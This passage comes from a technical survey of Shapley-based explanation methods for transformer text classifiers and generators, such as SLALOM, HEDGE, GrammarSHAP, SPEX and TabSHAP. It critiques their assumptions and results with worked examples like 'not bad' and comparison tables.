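$$\frac{0.0-(-2.6)}{2.5-(-2.6)}\approx 0.51$$

so the two words are about equally important. A text with twenty different words would need 39 runs, compared with a million for exact Shapley values.

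Real outputs only approximate the formula, and small errors make this calculation unstable, so Leemann and colleagues instead fit SLALOM to thousands of texts, using one of two procedures. SLALOM-eff draws random pairs of words from the review, runs the classifier on each pair and adjusts the values and importances by gradient descent. SLALOM-fidel deletes up to five tokens from the review at random, then alternates between optimizing the values and the importances, holding the other set fixed each time.

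With 5,000 partial texts per explanation, SLALOM-eff took 2.0 seconds, SLALOM-fidel 3.8, LIME 3.9 and SHAP 11.6. SLALOM-eff is fast because its partial texts are pairs of words, and a transformer processes two words much more quickly than a whole review. On BLOOM, a language model with seven billion parameters, SLALOM-eff took 0.6 seconds with 1,000 partial texts, while SHAP took 25.

Leemann and colleagues also used the two numbers to look for faults in a BERT film-review classifier. Words with high importance and strongly negative values included "anyway", "somehow" and "however", which have little to do with a film's quality. They made four small changes to a positive review, such as adding some of these words, and the classifier then labelled it negative, although its meaning was essentially the same.

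### How well the weighted average predicts

The main test of SLALOM removed up to ten random tokens from a review and compared the change in output with the change each explanation predicted. SLALOM-fidel had a mean squared error up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network. SHAP and LIME had errors similar to that method's.

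The comparison favours SLALOM-fidel because it learned from reviews with a few random deletions and was then tested on predicting the effect of similar deletions, while Kernel SHAP must also fit texts that have lost half or nearly all of their words. The artificial language provides a better test of the formula itself because SLALOM and the linear model were fitted to the same outputs. SLALOM's error was 45% to 72% lower than the linear model's for BERT and DistilBERT, and 11% to 34% lower for GPT-2. A weighted average therefore describes these transformers better than a sum, though only modestly better for GPT-2.

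It disappears in tests that use only the ranking of the words. An insertion test reverses the deletion test: it starts with an empty text and adds the highest-ranked words first, which should quickly restore the prediction. These are averages over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with the best SLALOM variant in each row:

| Test | SHAP | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, insertion (lower is better) | 0.032 | 0.032 |
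| Film reviews, deletion (higher is better) | 0.868 | 0.866 |
| Restaurant reviews, insertion (lower is better) | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| Restaurant reviews, deletion (higher is better) | 0.854 | 0.801 |

(One caption labels the first row as deletion, but the main text and the appendix treat it as insertion.) Both tests feed the classifier partial texts, so they share the bias towards methods that remove words in the same way. Even so, their results are no reason to prefer SLALOM for finding the most influential words.

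Ranking the words also requires merging each word's two numbers into one, and the derivation of this merged score contains an error. Leemann and colleagues correctly calculate that slightly strengthening a word's presence changes the output in proportion to $\alpha_i(c_i-g(x))$. They then drop $g(x)$ because it is the same for every word, and rank words by $c_i e^{s_i}$. But $\alpha_i$ multiplies $g(x)$, so the dropped term differs between words of different importance. Dropping it can also reverse a word's sign. Suppose a review consists of two equally important words, "good" with a value of 1 and "perfect" with a value of 2.5. SLALOM predicts 1.75 for the pair and 2.5 without "good", so "good" lowers the prediction even though its merged score is positive.

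### Where a weighted average fails

A weighted average can't be higher than the highest value or lower than the lowest, and "not bad" breaks this limit. With deletion, "not" alone scored −1 and "bad" alone −3, so SLALOM must put the pair between −3 and −1. The classifier gives it 2. The calculation that worked for "worst perfect" gives "not" a weight of

$$\frac{2-(-3)}{-1-(-3)}=2.5$$

and a weight can't exceed 1.

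Fitting the values to all three texts at once doesn't solve the problem. The total squared error is smallest when "not" has a value of 0.5 and nearly all the weight. SLALOM then predicts about 0.5 for both "not" and "not bad", which is 1.5 too high for the first and 1.5 too low for the second. SHAP's additive model at least predicts the correct score for the complete review.

The formula also ignores word order. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, so SLALOM gives them the same output. It assigns one value and one importance to each distinct token. If a review says that the acting was "not bad" and the ending was "bad", both occurrences of "bad" get the same two numbers, while SHAP can score them separately. In this respect SLALOM resembles a static embedding. It models how a word's weight depends on the other words in the text, but not how one word changes the meaning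 of another, and Leemann and colleagues say that it doesn't cover the meaning of phrases or clauses.

SLALOM doesn't fix the removal problem either. SLALOM-fidel alters the input less than SLALOM-eff, because a 200-token review with five tokens removed is still close to a real review. SLALOM-eff bases the whole explanation on random pairs of tokens, which may come from opposite ends of the review. If the classifier responds oddly to two-word texts, the values and importances will reflect that.

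### A Shapley game without partial texts

Computing an explanation from the complete text alone would avoid the removal problem. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) keeps the Shapley formula but defines $v(S)$ from attention weights instead of the classifier's output on partial texts.

They start with the attention that each token pays to every other token. They multiply each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how much the output would rise if that weight increased slightly, and count negative gradients as zero. Averaging over all layers and attention heads gives a number $M_{ij}$, roughly how much the attention from token $i$ to token $j$ supports the prediction. The simplest game adds up the attention that [CLS] pays to the words in a coalition:

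$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}M_{\mathrm{CLS},i}$$

Word $i$ contributes $M_{\mathrm{CLS},i}$ to every coalition in this game, so that is its Shapley value, and averaging over the orders in which words join adds no information. The game is additive by construction, so "not" and "bad" can't interact in it.

A second game gives a coalition the attention that its members pay to one another. For a text of $N$ words, the formula that Eggen and colleagues derive simplifies to

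$$\phi_i=\frac12\sum_{j\neq i}(M_{ij}+M_{ji})+\frac{M_{ii}-\bar M_{-i}}{N}$$

where $\bar M_{-i}$ is the average attention that the other words pay to themselves. Each word gets half of the attention it exchanges with every other word, plus a small correction. A third game counts only the stronger direction of attention in each pair. Eggen and colleagues say that this rules out a similar shortcut, so they sample 100 coalitions for longer texts. But the larger of two fixed numbers is itself a fixed number, so the same derivation works and sampling is unnecessary.

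All three games need only one forward and one backward pass through the model. Eggen and colleagues compared them with SHAP on BERT classifiers. These are the comprehensiveness scores, with the top-ranked words masked (higher is better):

| Method | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDb) | News topics (AG News) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from [CLS], no gradients | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
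| Attention between words, with gradients | 0.166 | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| Attention from [CLS], with gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

The [CLS] game with gradients roughly matched SHAP on the short reviews, beat it on the long ones and lost to it on the news. On sufficiency, SHAP was ahead on all three datasets, though its lead on the short reviews was within the uncertainty. This is a good result for a method that never runs the classifier on a partial text, given that the tests mask words, as SHAP does by default. Game theory contributes little to it, though, since the Shapley formula changes nothing in the best of the three games.

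The methods also select different words. For the negative review "complete lack of originality, cleverness or even visible effort", the [CLS] game selected "lack", "complete" and "of", while SHAP selected "lack", "or" and "even".

The [CLS] game measures how much the classifier draws from each position, not how much each word matters. The score for "bad" may include the effect of "not", as it may when a contextual embedding is erased. The game sets negative gradients to zero, so no word can count against the prediction, even the only complaint in a favourable review. The scores add up to the total attention in the game rather than the classifier's output, so local accuracy holds for the game but not for the model. Eggen and colleagues accept that the values are faithful to the classifier only to the extent that the attention game captures the classifier's behaviour.

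They also compared attention weights with interactions measured on the model's outputs. In a preliminary look at selected sentences, the correlations were weak and inconsistent, but became stronger when they used gradients instead of attention weights. Heavy attention between "not" and "bad" is therefore poor evidence that the classifier has combined the two words into a positive meaning.

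## Scoring phrases and word pairs instead of single words

If "not" and "bad" act together, SHAP can remove them together. Its formula doesn't specify what a feature is, so a feature can be a phrase, though deciding which words belong together is the hard part. With "not bad" as one feature, the only coalitions left are the full review and the empty text. The phrase scores 2, and the classifier never rates "not" or "bad" alone.

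### From word pieces to words

The smallest useful group is a single word, because BERT's tokenizer splits rare words into pieces that SHAP would otherwise remove separately. *BERT meets Shapley* (Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues, 2021) introduces TransSHAP, which prevents this by dividing a text into whole words, emojis and some punctuation marks, and numbering each one. Kernel SHAP then treats these numbers like a row in a table. BERT's tokenizer splits the words into pieces only after Kernel SHAP has altered the text, so Kernel SHAP keeps or removes a word like "Leiden" as a whole.

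TransSHAP also displays the scores as bars in sentence order. In a survey, 38 people, mostly with some experience of classifiers or explanation methods, compared this display with those of LIME and SHAP on one example. On average, they rated TransSHAP's layout 3.66 out of 5, LIME's 3.13 and SHAP's 2.42. In the overall ranking, 54.3% chose LIME, 40.0% TransSHAP and 5.7% SHAP. TransSHAP's scores are ordinary SHAP values, so the survey measured how much people liked the charts, not whether the scores were right.

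TransSHAP does not solve the removal problem. It replaces removed words with random ones, and Kokalj and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting texts can be ungrammatical or uninformative. For future work, they propose better replacements and larger units of linked words.

### Neighbouring words

*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) had already restricted coalitions to words that are close together. L-Shapley applies the Shapley formula only to a word and its neighbours up to $k$ positions away. The paper's example is the negative review "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." With $k=2$, the neighbourhood of "not" is "It is not heartwarming or", and all other words are absent from every coalition.

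One of the coalitions in this neighbourhood is "It not heartwarming", which hardly ever occurs in real text. C-Shapley avoids it by adding a word only when the result is an unbroken run, such as "not heartwarming" or "is not heartwarming". It still produces some gaps, because removing "not" from "is not heartwarming" leaves a blank between "is" and "heartwarming".

Both methods are cheap. For a twenty-word text and $k=2$, L-Shapley needs about 320 runs of the model and C-Shapley fewer, compared with a million for exact Shapley values. But the model never reads more than five words at a time. C-Shapley gives a run of $m$ words the weight

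$$\frac{2}{m(m+1)(m+2)}$$

so with $k=2$, just over half of the total weight goes to comparing the word on its own with an empty text. In an ordinary Shapley value for a twenty-word sentence, that comparison gets one twentieth. The change is a poor fit for "not", which, as Chen, Song and colleagues themselves observe, has no sentiment in isolation.

L-Shapley is also provably close to the exact Shapley value when a word depends only weakly on the words outside its neighbourhood. If that dependence is at most $\varepsilon$, the expected error is at most $4\varepsilon$. This gives no assurance when "not" and "bad" are ten words apart. The proof also assumes exact conditional probabilities, whereas the experiments replace removed words with padding tokens. And a small error only means that the score is close to the Shapley value, which has its own difficulties with text.

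### Groups within groups

The SHAP library's partition explainer covers the whole text and organises it into groups. It computes Owen values, a version of Shapley values that uses only the orders in which the members of each group join consecutively.

The invented review "Not bad, funny" shows the difference. Suppose the classifier gives these scores when we delete words and ignore the comma:

| Words kept | Score |
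|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| bad | −3 |
| funny | 3 |
| not, bad | 2 |
| not, funny | −3 |
| bad, funny | 0 |
| not, bad, funny | 5 |

Deleting "bad" leaves "Not funny", which reverses the verdict. This lowers the ordinary Shapley value of "funny", because in one of the six possible orders "funny" is added after "not" but before "bad", and reduces the model's score by 2. The Owen value excludes that order if "not" and "bad" form a group.

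| Method | "not" | "bad" | "funny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.17 | 1.67 | 2.17 |
| Owen value, "not" grouped with "bad" | 0.75 | 1.25 | 3 |
| Owen value, "bad" grouped with "funny" | 2 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

With the sensible grouping, "funny" always adds 3, and "not bad" gets a total of 2, its score as a phrase. According to SHAP's documentation, a group's total credit doesn't depend on how the model behaves when the group is broken up. That behavior still affects how the credit is divided within the group. In the order "funny", "not", "bad", adding "not" creates "Not funny" and lowers the score from 3 to −3, which counts against "not". In the original two-word review, the Owen value changes nothing, so "bad" still scores 0.

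The partition explainer applies the same rule to a tree of nested groups. In a balanced binary tree over 16 words, every word is four levels down. At each level, the branch next to it is either wholly present or wholly absent, so the word can join $2^4=16$ coalitions instead of $2^{15}=32{,}768$. With $n$ words, each word can join $n$ coalitions, which is why the documented running time is quadratic.

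With grouping, half of the other words are still missing on average when "bad" is scored, as with the ordinary Shapley value, but they go missing in blocks. The average stays the same because if an order keeps groups together, so does its reverse, and a word that comes before "bad" in one comes after it in the other.

The last row of the table shows the effect of a bad tree: grouping "bad" with "funny" gives "funny" a score of 1.75, which is further from 3 than the score without groups. According to SHAP's documentation, the function that builds the default tree for text takes only the text as input, so the tree is the same for every classifier that uses the same tokenizer. Mosca and colleagues, in their review of SHAP methods, instead describe the explainer's groups as based on interactions between words.

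The explainer may also stop before it reaches single words. When model runs are limited, it often assigns credit to a phrase as a whole, which SHAP's *Partition explainer* page describes as suitable for text. For "not bad", a score of 2 for the phrase would be more informative than scores of 2 and 0 for its two words.

### Splitting where the interaction is weakest

HEDGE, short for Hierarchical Explanation via Divisive Generation, uses the classifier to build the tree. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, start with the whole text and repeatedly split it where the two sides interact least. For two pieces of text $A$ and $B$ with nothing else present, the interaction is

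$$I(A,B)=v(A\cup B)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\varnothing)$$

For "not" and "bad", this gives 2 − (−1) − (−3) + 0 = 6, three times the larger of the two words' Shapley values.

"Not bad, funny" can split in two places. The interaction between "not" and "bad, funny" is 5 − (−1) − 0 + 0 = 6, while the interaction between "not bad" and "funny" is 5 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 0. HEDGE splits where the interaction is weakest, so it splits before "funny" and keeps "not bad" intact. When a text has more pieces, HEDGE averages the interaction over the presence and absence of neighbouring pieces and leaves everything further away blank.

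As written, HEDGE selects the lowest interaction, not the one closest to zero. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 95% probability of being positive when only "great" or only "wonderful" is present, 99% when both are and 50% when neither is. The interaction is 0.99 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.50 = −0.41, so HEDGE would separate these two words before separating phrases that have no effect on each other.

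HEDGE then scores each phrase from the classifier's output on that phrase alone. These scores aren't Shapley values, and they don't add up to the output for the full text. But for "not bad" they would be −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and 2 for the phrase, so a reader could see that the combination reverses the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, HEDGE identified "not a bad" as the key phrase when BERT correctly judged a review positive. An LSTM, an older type of network, judged the same review negative, and its tree showed no such interaction between "not" and "bad".

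The main test deleted the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. In a separate test, nine people saw the highest-scoring words or phrases from 100 film reviews and guessed what an LSTM had predicted. Higher is better throughout:

| Method | Deletion, BERT on SST-2 | Deletion, BERT on IMDb | Correct guesses, LSTM on IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.060 | 0.85 |
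| Kernel SHAP | 0.411 | 0.223 | 0.56 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.462 | 0.355 | 0.78 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.464 | 0.335 | 0.82 |
| HEDGE | 0.479 | 0.411 | 0.89 |

HEDGE came first in every column, but the deletion test didn't evaluate phrases because it used only single-word scores from the bottom of the tree. Each of these scores is the classifier's response to a one-word text, and the result shows that these responses rank words well for deletion. Leave-one-out did better than HEDGE when the test removed fewer words.

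The guessing test does involve phrases of up to five words. HEDGE beat LIME by only four percentage points on 100 reviews, which could easily be chance, but it beat Kernel SHAP by much more. When HEDGE explained BERT instead of the LSTM, the share of correct guesses fell to 0.75. Chen, Zheng and Ji suggest a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as the reason. Another possible reason is that BERT uses the surrounding text more, so a short phrase reveals less about its prediction.

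They also scattered the words of each review's top phrase across the rest of the text. BERT's confidence in its prediction fell by about 12 points on SST-2 and 10 on IMDb, compared with 2 and 5 for the LSTM. This fits the idea that BERT relies on the phrases as units. But scattering any phrase damages a sentence, and they didn't test the effect of scattering randomly chosen phrases.

### Groups from grammar

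A parser can supply the groups without running the classifier. *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) uses a constituency parse, which divides a sentence into clauses, phrases and words. At each level, Kernel SHAP treats a whole phrase as one feature, so the phrase's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores. In "Not bad, funny", the Shapley values of "not" and "bad" add up to 2.83, but "not bad" scores 2 when treated as one feature.

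They first filled the gaps with background data, but a separator token in that data received high scores because it changed the length of the sentence. Switching to [MASK] removed the problem and made the method 60 times faster. On a laptop, an explanation then took about 3 minutes, compared with 2 seconds for the partition explainer and an hour for Kernel SHAP with word scores summed by phrase. In their examples, GrammarSHAP finds favourable and unfavourable phrases within the same review, while the partition explainer gives coarser results. They judged quality only by reading such examples.

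*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses a sentence's dependency tree to limit which coalitions of words it considers when explaining language models that predict the next word. The tree usually has the main verb at the top, the words that depend on it one level down, and so on. An allowed coalition contains every word above some level and any selection of words at that level. A word can join only coalitions that contain nothing deeper in the tree than itself.

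The word at the top can therefore join only the empty text. In "not bad", that word is "bad", so its score is −3. "Not" can join the empty text, which changes the review's score by −1, or "bad", which changes it by 5, so the score for "not" is the average, 2. These scores describe the phrase better than the Shapley values of 0 for "bad" and 2 for "not", but they add up to −1 for a review that scores 2.

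SyntaxShap's scores don't add up to the correct total because it averages over a list of coalitions, whereas the Owen value still averages over complete orders in which words can join. Amara and colleagues accept that the scores don't add up, but they attribute this to language models, whose outputs can fall when a word is added. That can't be the reason, because Shapley values add up correctly for such outputs too.

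To test SyntaxShap, they kept the highest-scoring half of each sentence and measured how much the probabilities of the model's ten likeliest next words changed. Lower is better:

| Method | Mistral 7B, negation | Mistral 7B, stories | GPT-2, negation | GPT-2, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.574 | 0.657 | 0.501 | 0.578 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.594 | 0.705 | 0.239 | 0.253 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.251 | 0.284 |
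| Partition explainer | 0.599 | 0.667 | 0.462 | 0.551 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.357 |

A variant that gives more weight to words near the top of the tree did even better on the negation sentences, scoring 0.449 for Mistral and 0.259 for GPT-2.

SyntaxShap beat the partition explainer in every column, by a wide margin for GPT-2. It also beat leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values for Mistral, but it lost to both for GPT-2. Its lead for Mistral is weak evidence that grammar helps, because leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values did worse than random scores there on all three of the paper's datasets. Both methods work well for GPT-2, so something in their implementation or in the test may not suit Mistral.

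A smaller experiment used 22 sentences in which Mistral ignored a negation, as in "A father is not a father". SyntaxShap still ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80% of them. Amara and colleagues conclude that the model reasons differently from people, but the experiment can't rule out that the scores are wrong. Deleting the negation and comparing Mistral's predictions would have been a more direct check.

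SyntaxShap handles one sentence at a time and needs a correct parse. The SyntaxShap paper recommends the method only for English sentences without convoluted grammar.

### Scoring the interaction itself

A method can also report the interaction as a separate score. The explanation of "not bad" would then be −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and 6 for the pair. These scores still add up to 2, but they show the interaction separately, whereas Shapley values divide it between the two words.

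Longer texts have many more groups of words to score. Twenty words form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and just over a million groups of any size. A thousand words form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. The number of groups of up to $d$ words in a text of $n$ words grows roughly as $n^d$. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) reports that earlier methods could handle only about 20 features for this reason.

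SPEX handles about a thousand by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It records each masked text as a row of ones and zeros, with ones for the visible words, and writes the model's output as a sum of patterns:

$$f(m)=\sum_k(-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle}F(k)$$

Here $m$ is the row of ones and zeros, $k$ is a group of words, and $\langle m,k\rangle$ is the number of those words that are visible. For "not bad", $F$ is −0.5 for the empty group, −1 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 1.5 for the pair, so the pair has the largest value. SPEX chooses its masked texts using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages from noisy transmissions. This lets it find the few large values of $F$ without testing every group.

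In the paper's example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX identifies the pair as a double negative. SPEX also predicted the model's outputs on randomly masked texts up to 20% better than single-word methods. That test measures how well an explanation fits those outputs, so it can't show whether the outputs are meaningful.

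SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs, while *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It narrows the search using the observation that when a large group of words interacts, smaller groups within it usually interact too.

### Idioms and grammar in GPT-2 and BERT

Researchers can also use interactions to study how a model combines words in general. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) measured interactions between pairs of tokens in Wikipedia text, using GPT-2 and BERT. Because each model predicts a token from its whole vocabulary, the study computed an interaction for every possible output and combined these into one overall size, which discards the sign.

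Tokens that were close together interacted more than distant ones in both models, so Singhvi and colleagues compared only pairs at the same distance from each other and from the predicted token. Pairs inside fixed expressions interacted more than the average pair. In both models, the effect was stronger for idioms such as "close call", whose words lose their usual meanings, than for expressions such as "near miss", whose words keep them. Words in both kinds of expression often occur together, so the difference suggests that the models respond to an idiom's meaning as well as its frequency.

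The results for grammar are less convincing. In GPT-2, tokens closer in the dependency tree interacted more at every distance where the result was statistically significant. In BERT, some correlations were negative and others positive. The paper calls the GPT-2 rank correlations strong, but they are only between −0.05 and −0.09, and each accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks.

The preprint of the same study, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), reported the opposite result, that interactions followed grammar more closely in BERT than in GPT-2. The preprint cut sentences to 50 tokens, and the later version cut them to 20. Because the finding reversed between versions and the correlations are so small, it isn't a reliable basis for grouping words by grammar in one type of model and not the other.

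The preprint removes tokens by replacing them with the tokenizer's padding token. Neither model learned to treat padding in the middle of a sentence as a missing word. This affects idioms and other pairs alike, so it is a bigger problem for the interaction score of any one pair than for comparisons between pairs.

### When the groups are wrong

Most grouping methods choose phrases that make sense to people or that a parser identifies, but the model may combine words differently. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) makes the same point about images, where the usefulness of Owen values depends heavily on how the method divides the picture. For text, *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the groups, and study participants found the resulting explanations more useful than those of the partition explainer. People prefer groups that match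 their own reading, but this doesn't mean the model uses them.

Methods that group only neighbouring words also have trouble when related words are far apart. In "I did not, whatever my sister tells you, find it bad", they can't put "not" and "bad" together without including everything between them. HEDGE has this restriction. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification* (2022) criticised earlier methods for joining only adjacent groups, and *PE* (2024) describes as slow an algorithm that lifts the restriction. A dependency tree handles the example better because it connects words by their grammatical role, but it doesn't help when the related words are in different sentences.

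All these methods still give the model partial texts. HEDGE, L-Shapley and C-Shapley use padding tokens, GrammarSHAP and SPEX use [MASK], and SyntaxShap uses an attention mask. Removing whole phrases avoids some of the strangest fragments, but measuring an interaction within a phrase requires breaking it up. In "Not bad, funny", the interaction between "not" and "funny" is 0 when "bad" is present and −5 when its removal leaves "not funny", which the reviewer never wrote. The usual interaction index is the average of these two values, −2.5.

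Interaction scores are also more sensitive to unreliable outputs than Shapley values. If the output for "not [MASK]" shifts by one point, each word's Shapley value changes by only half a point, but their interaction score changes by a full point.

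## SHAP for models that generate text

Most of the models discussed so far were classifiers, which return a number for any text, even garbled text. The Shapley formula works by subtracting such numbers, so it can't be applied directly to the text a chatbot returns. Before SHAP can explain a reply, someone has to choose how to turn it into a number, and that choice affects $v(S)$ as much as the removal method does.

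### From a reply to a number

Suppose a user asks "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris." To measure how much "France" mattered, we could remove it from the question, let the model write a new reply, and compare the two replies, usually by converting each to a single embedding and taking their cosine similarity. This works even for a chatbot that a company offers only through a paid interface. But any change in the reply lowers the similarity, so the similarity doesn't show how the word changed the reply. It can also stay high when the answer becomes wrong, because "The capital of France is Lyon" differs from the original reply by only one word.

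If we have access to the model's probabilities, we can instead keep the original reply $r$ fixed and compute how likely the model is to produce it from the remaining words:

$$P(r\mid x_S)=\prod_t P(r_t\mid x_S,\,r_{<t})$$

Here $r_t$ is the reply's token at position $t$, and $r_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. This involves no sampling, so a coalition gets the same value every time, apart from small rounding differences. However, the reply can reveal the removed word. Without "France" in the question, the model is unlikely to begin with "The capital of France", but once those words are in place, "Paris" is about as likely as before. Removing "France" therefore lowers the probability of "France" in the reply but barely changes that of "Paris", the word the user cares about.

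Some tasks allow only a few answers, such as "yes" and "no". For these tasks, we can read the probability of each answer at the first position of the reply and treat the generator as a classifier.

### When one coalition has many values

TokenSHAP (Goldshmidt and Horovicz, 2024) is an early method of the first kind. It treats the tokens of a prompt as players, samples coalitions at random, and scores each new reply by its similarity to the original one. According to *TABSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026), methods in this style compute a token's score as the average value of the sampled coalitions that include the token minus the average value of those that don't.

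This calculation is simple, but it doesn't give the Shapley value. For "not bad" with deletion, the three non-empty texts scored −1 ("not"), −3 ("bad") and 2 (both). The average score is 0.5 with "not" and −3 without it, so "not" gets 3.5. "Bad" gets −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5. Their Shapley values were 2 and 0. For longer prompts, this difference of averages approaches the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, if the method draws coalitions uniformly.

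The replies bring a further difficulty, because chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability. The same partial prompt can then produce two different replies, and so two different values of $v(S)$. *llmSHAP* works out which Shapley axioms survive this under four ways of computing the scores. The last column gives the approximate number of replies needed for a prompt with ten features:

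| Method | Scores add up | Symmetry | Dummy axiom | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new reply each time | no | yes | yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley value, stored replies | yes | yes | yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three features | no | no | yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | 11 |

In an exact Shapley calculation, the values of the intermediate coalitions cancel when we add up the scores, leaving only the values of the full and empty prompts. If the model writes a new reply each time a coalition comes up, the same coalition can get different values, which no longer cancel.

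The two "yes" entries in the first row are weaker guarantees than they seem. When replies are random, even a word the model ignores will appear to change the value, because replies to equivalent prompts differ by chance. The dummy axiom holds, but its condition is almost never met. *llmSHAP* acknowledges that these guarantees apply only if the condition is observed.

The proof of symmetry has a gap because it treats $v(S)$ as a single number per coalition. Suppose a prompt has two words, each of which alone produces a reply with a similarity of 0.4 to the original, while an empty prompt produces 0.1. The full prompt is run separately for each word's score, and suppose the two replies have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7. The first word then gets ½(0.4 − 0.1) + ½(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.40 and the second gets 0.30, although both words meet the axiom's condition for equal scores. The scores add up to 0.70,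 whereas the two runs of the full prompt are 0.8 and 0.6 above the empty one.

Storing the first reply to each coalition and reusing it restores all three properties and, in this example, cuts the number of replies by a factor of ten. However, the explanation then describes only one set of random draws. The scores change if we clear the store and start again, and *llmSHAP* warns that users may think the model is less random than it is. A sensible compromise is to generate several replies per coalition and store their average value, which reduces the noise and keeps the axioms but requires several times as many replies.

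The sliding window needs less computation because it calculates Shapley values for three neighbouring features at a time and leaves the rest of the prompt in place. It moves along by one feature and averages each feature's scores over the windows that contain it. *llmSHAP* uses an example with four features, $a$ to $d$, and a window of two to prove that the resulting scores can violate symmetry. The values are 1 for the pairs $ab$ and $bc$, 2 for all four features and 0 otherwise, so $a$ and $c$ are interchangeable. The paper's calculation leaves out the features outside the window, contrary to its own algorithm. With those features present, the scores are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, which add up to 3.25 instead of 2. The scores for $a$ and $c$ still differ, so the method still violates symmetry.

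Because the window never removes more than three features from a prompt, the model mostly receives nearly complete text. This is an advantage for contextual embeddings that the table doesn't show. However, the method can measure an interaction between "not" and "bad" only if they are close together. If they are ten words apart, it never removes both at once.

The paper's experiment used gpt-4.1-mini, with prompts that listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the likely disease. Each symptom was a feature, and the sampling was only slightly random. Scores from stored replies agreed most steadily with the reference scores, which came from new replies. Agreement fluctuated most for leave-one-out, and the sliding window fell in between. The reference scores were random too, so even a perfect method would have disagreed with them a little. A list of symptoms is also an easy case, because it still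 makes sense with one symptom missing.

### "Age: 50" without the 5

TabSHAP, a method by Chaudhary and colleagues, explains language models that read table rows as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private". It relies on the fact that a list still makes sense after an item is removed. Removing a single token can instead change an item's value. A tokenizer may split "50" into "5" and "0", and removing the "5" from "Age: 50" leaves "Age: 0". The model would then be responding to a description of a newborn with a job, and SHAP would attribute that response to the missing "5".

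TabSHAP therefore treats each field as one feature and removes the name and the value together. If age is absent, the prompt simply doesn't mention age. Chaudhary and colleagues also avoid random replies by reading the answer's probabilities at the end of the prompt. They look at the ten likeliest next tokens, add up those that mean the same answer, such as "Yes" and "yes", and rescale the totals to sum to one. The value of a coalition is

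$$v(S)=1-\frac{\mathrm{JSD}(P_{\text{full}}\,\|\,P_S)}{\ln 2}$$

where $P_{\text{full}}$ and $P_S$ are the answer probabilities for the full and partial rows. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when they are identical and $\ln 2$ when they don't overlap, so $v(S)$ runs from 1 down to 0.

This distance doesn't show whether removing a field raises or lowers the predicted probability. Suppose the full row gives a 70% probability of a high income. Removing one field lowers it to 50%, and removing another raises it to 87%. Both coalitions have a value of about 0.97, so the explanation doesn't show which field supported the prediction and which counted against it. That is a serious omission for an applicant who wants to know what to improve.

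TabSHAP's final step makes the scores even harder to interpret. It subtracts the lowest score from all of them and rescales the results to sum to one. If three fields have raw scores of 0.3, 0 and −0.1, their final scores are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so the second field gets a fifth of the credit even though it had no effect on average.

Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model on census income data (14 fields per row) and heart disease data (13 fields). They used up to 800 coalitions per explanation. When they deleted fields in the order of TabSHAP's ranking, the model's confidence fell faster than with a random ranking or one from XGBoost, a conventional model for tables. The test removes fields exactly as TabSHAP does, and the XGBoost ranking explains a different model, so TabSHAP had an advantage over both. The TabSHAP and XGBoost rankings were still fairly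 similar on the census data, with a correlation of about 0.65. The language model gave more weight to fields with descriptive text, such as occupation and education, while XGBoost gave more to numeric fields, such as weekly hours.

Removing whole fields works because each field states a complete fact. "Workclass:private" means the same with or without the age, just as "high income" kept its meaning in the loan table whatever the debt. Its contextual embeddings may still change. People also leave fields blank on real forms. A row with seven of its fourteen fields still describes a possible person, though it may be out of distribution for a model fine-tuned only on complete rows.

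Ordinary prose has no such fields. In "She returned the laptop because it was not fast enough", removing "the laptop" leaves "it" without a referent, and removing "not" reverses the reason for the return. Grouping words by syntax can keep "not fast enough" together, but the reader still needs the rest of the sentence to know what wasn't fast enough. TabSHAP's approach suits inputs that are already divided into parts, such as forms, lists of symptoms and perhaps separate documents in a prompt.

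### Six removal methods for pictures and questions

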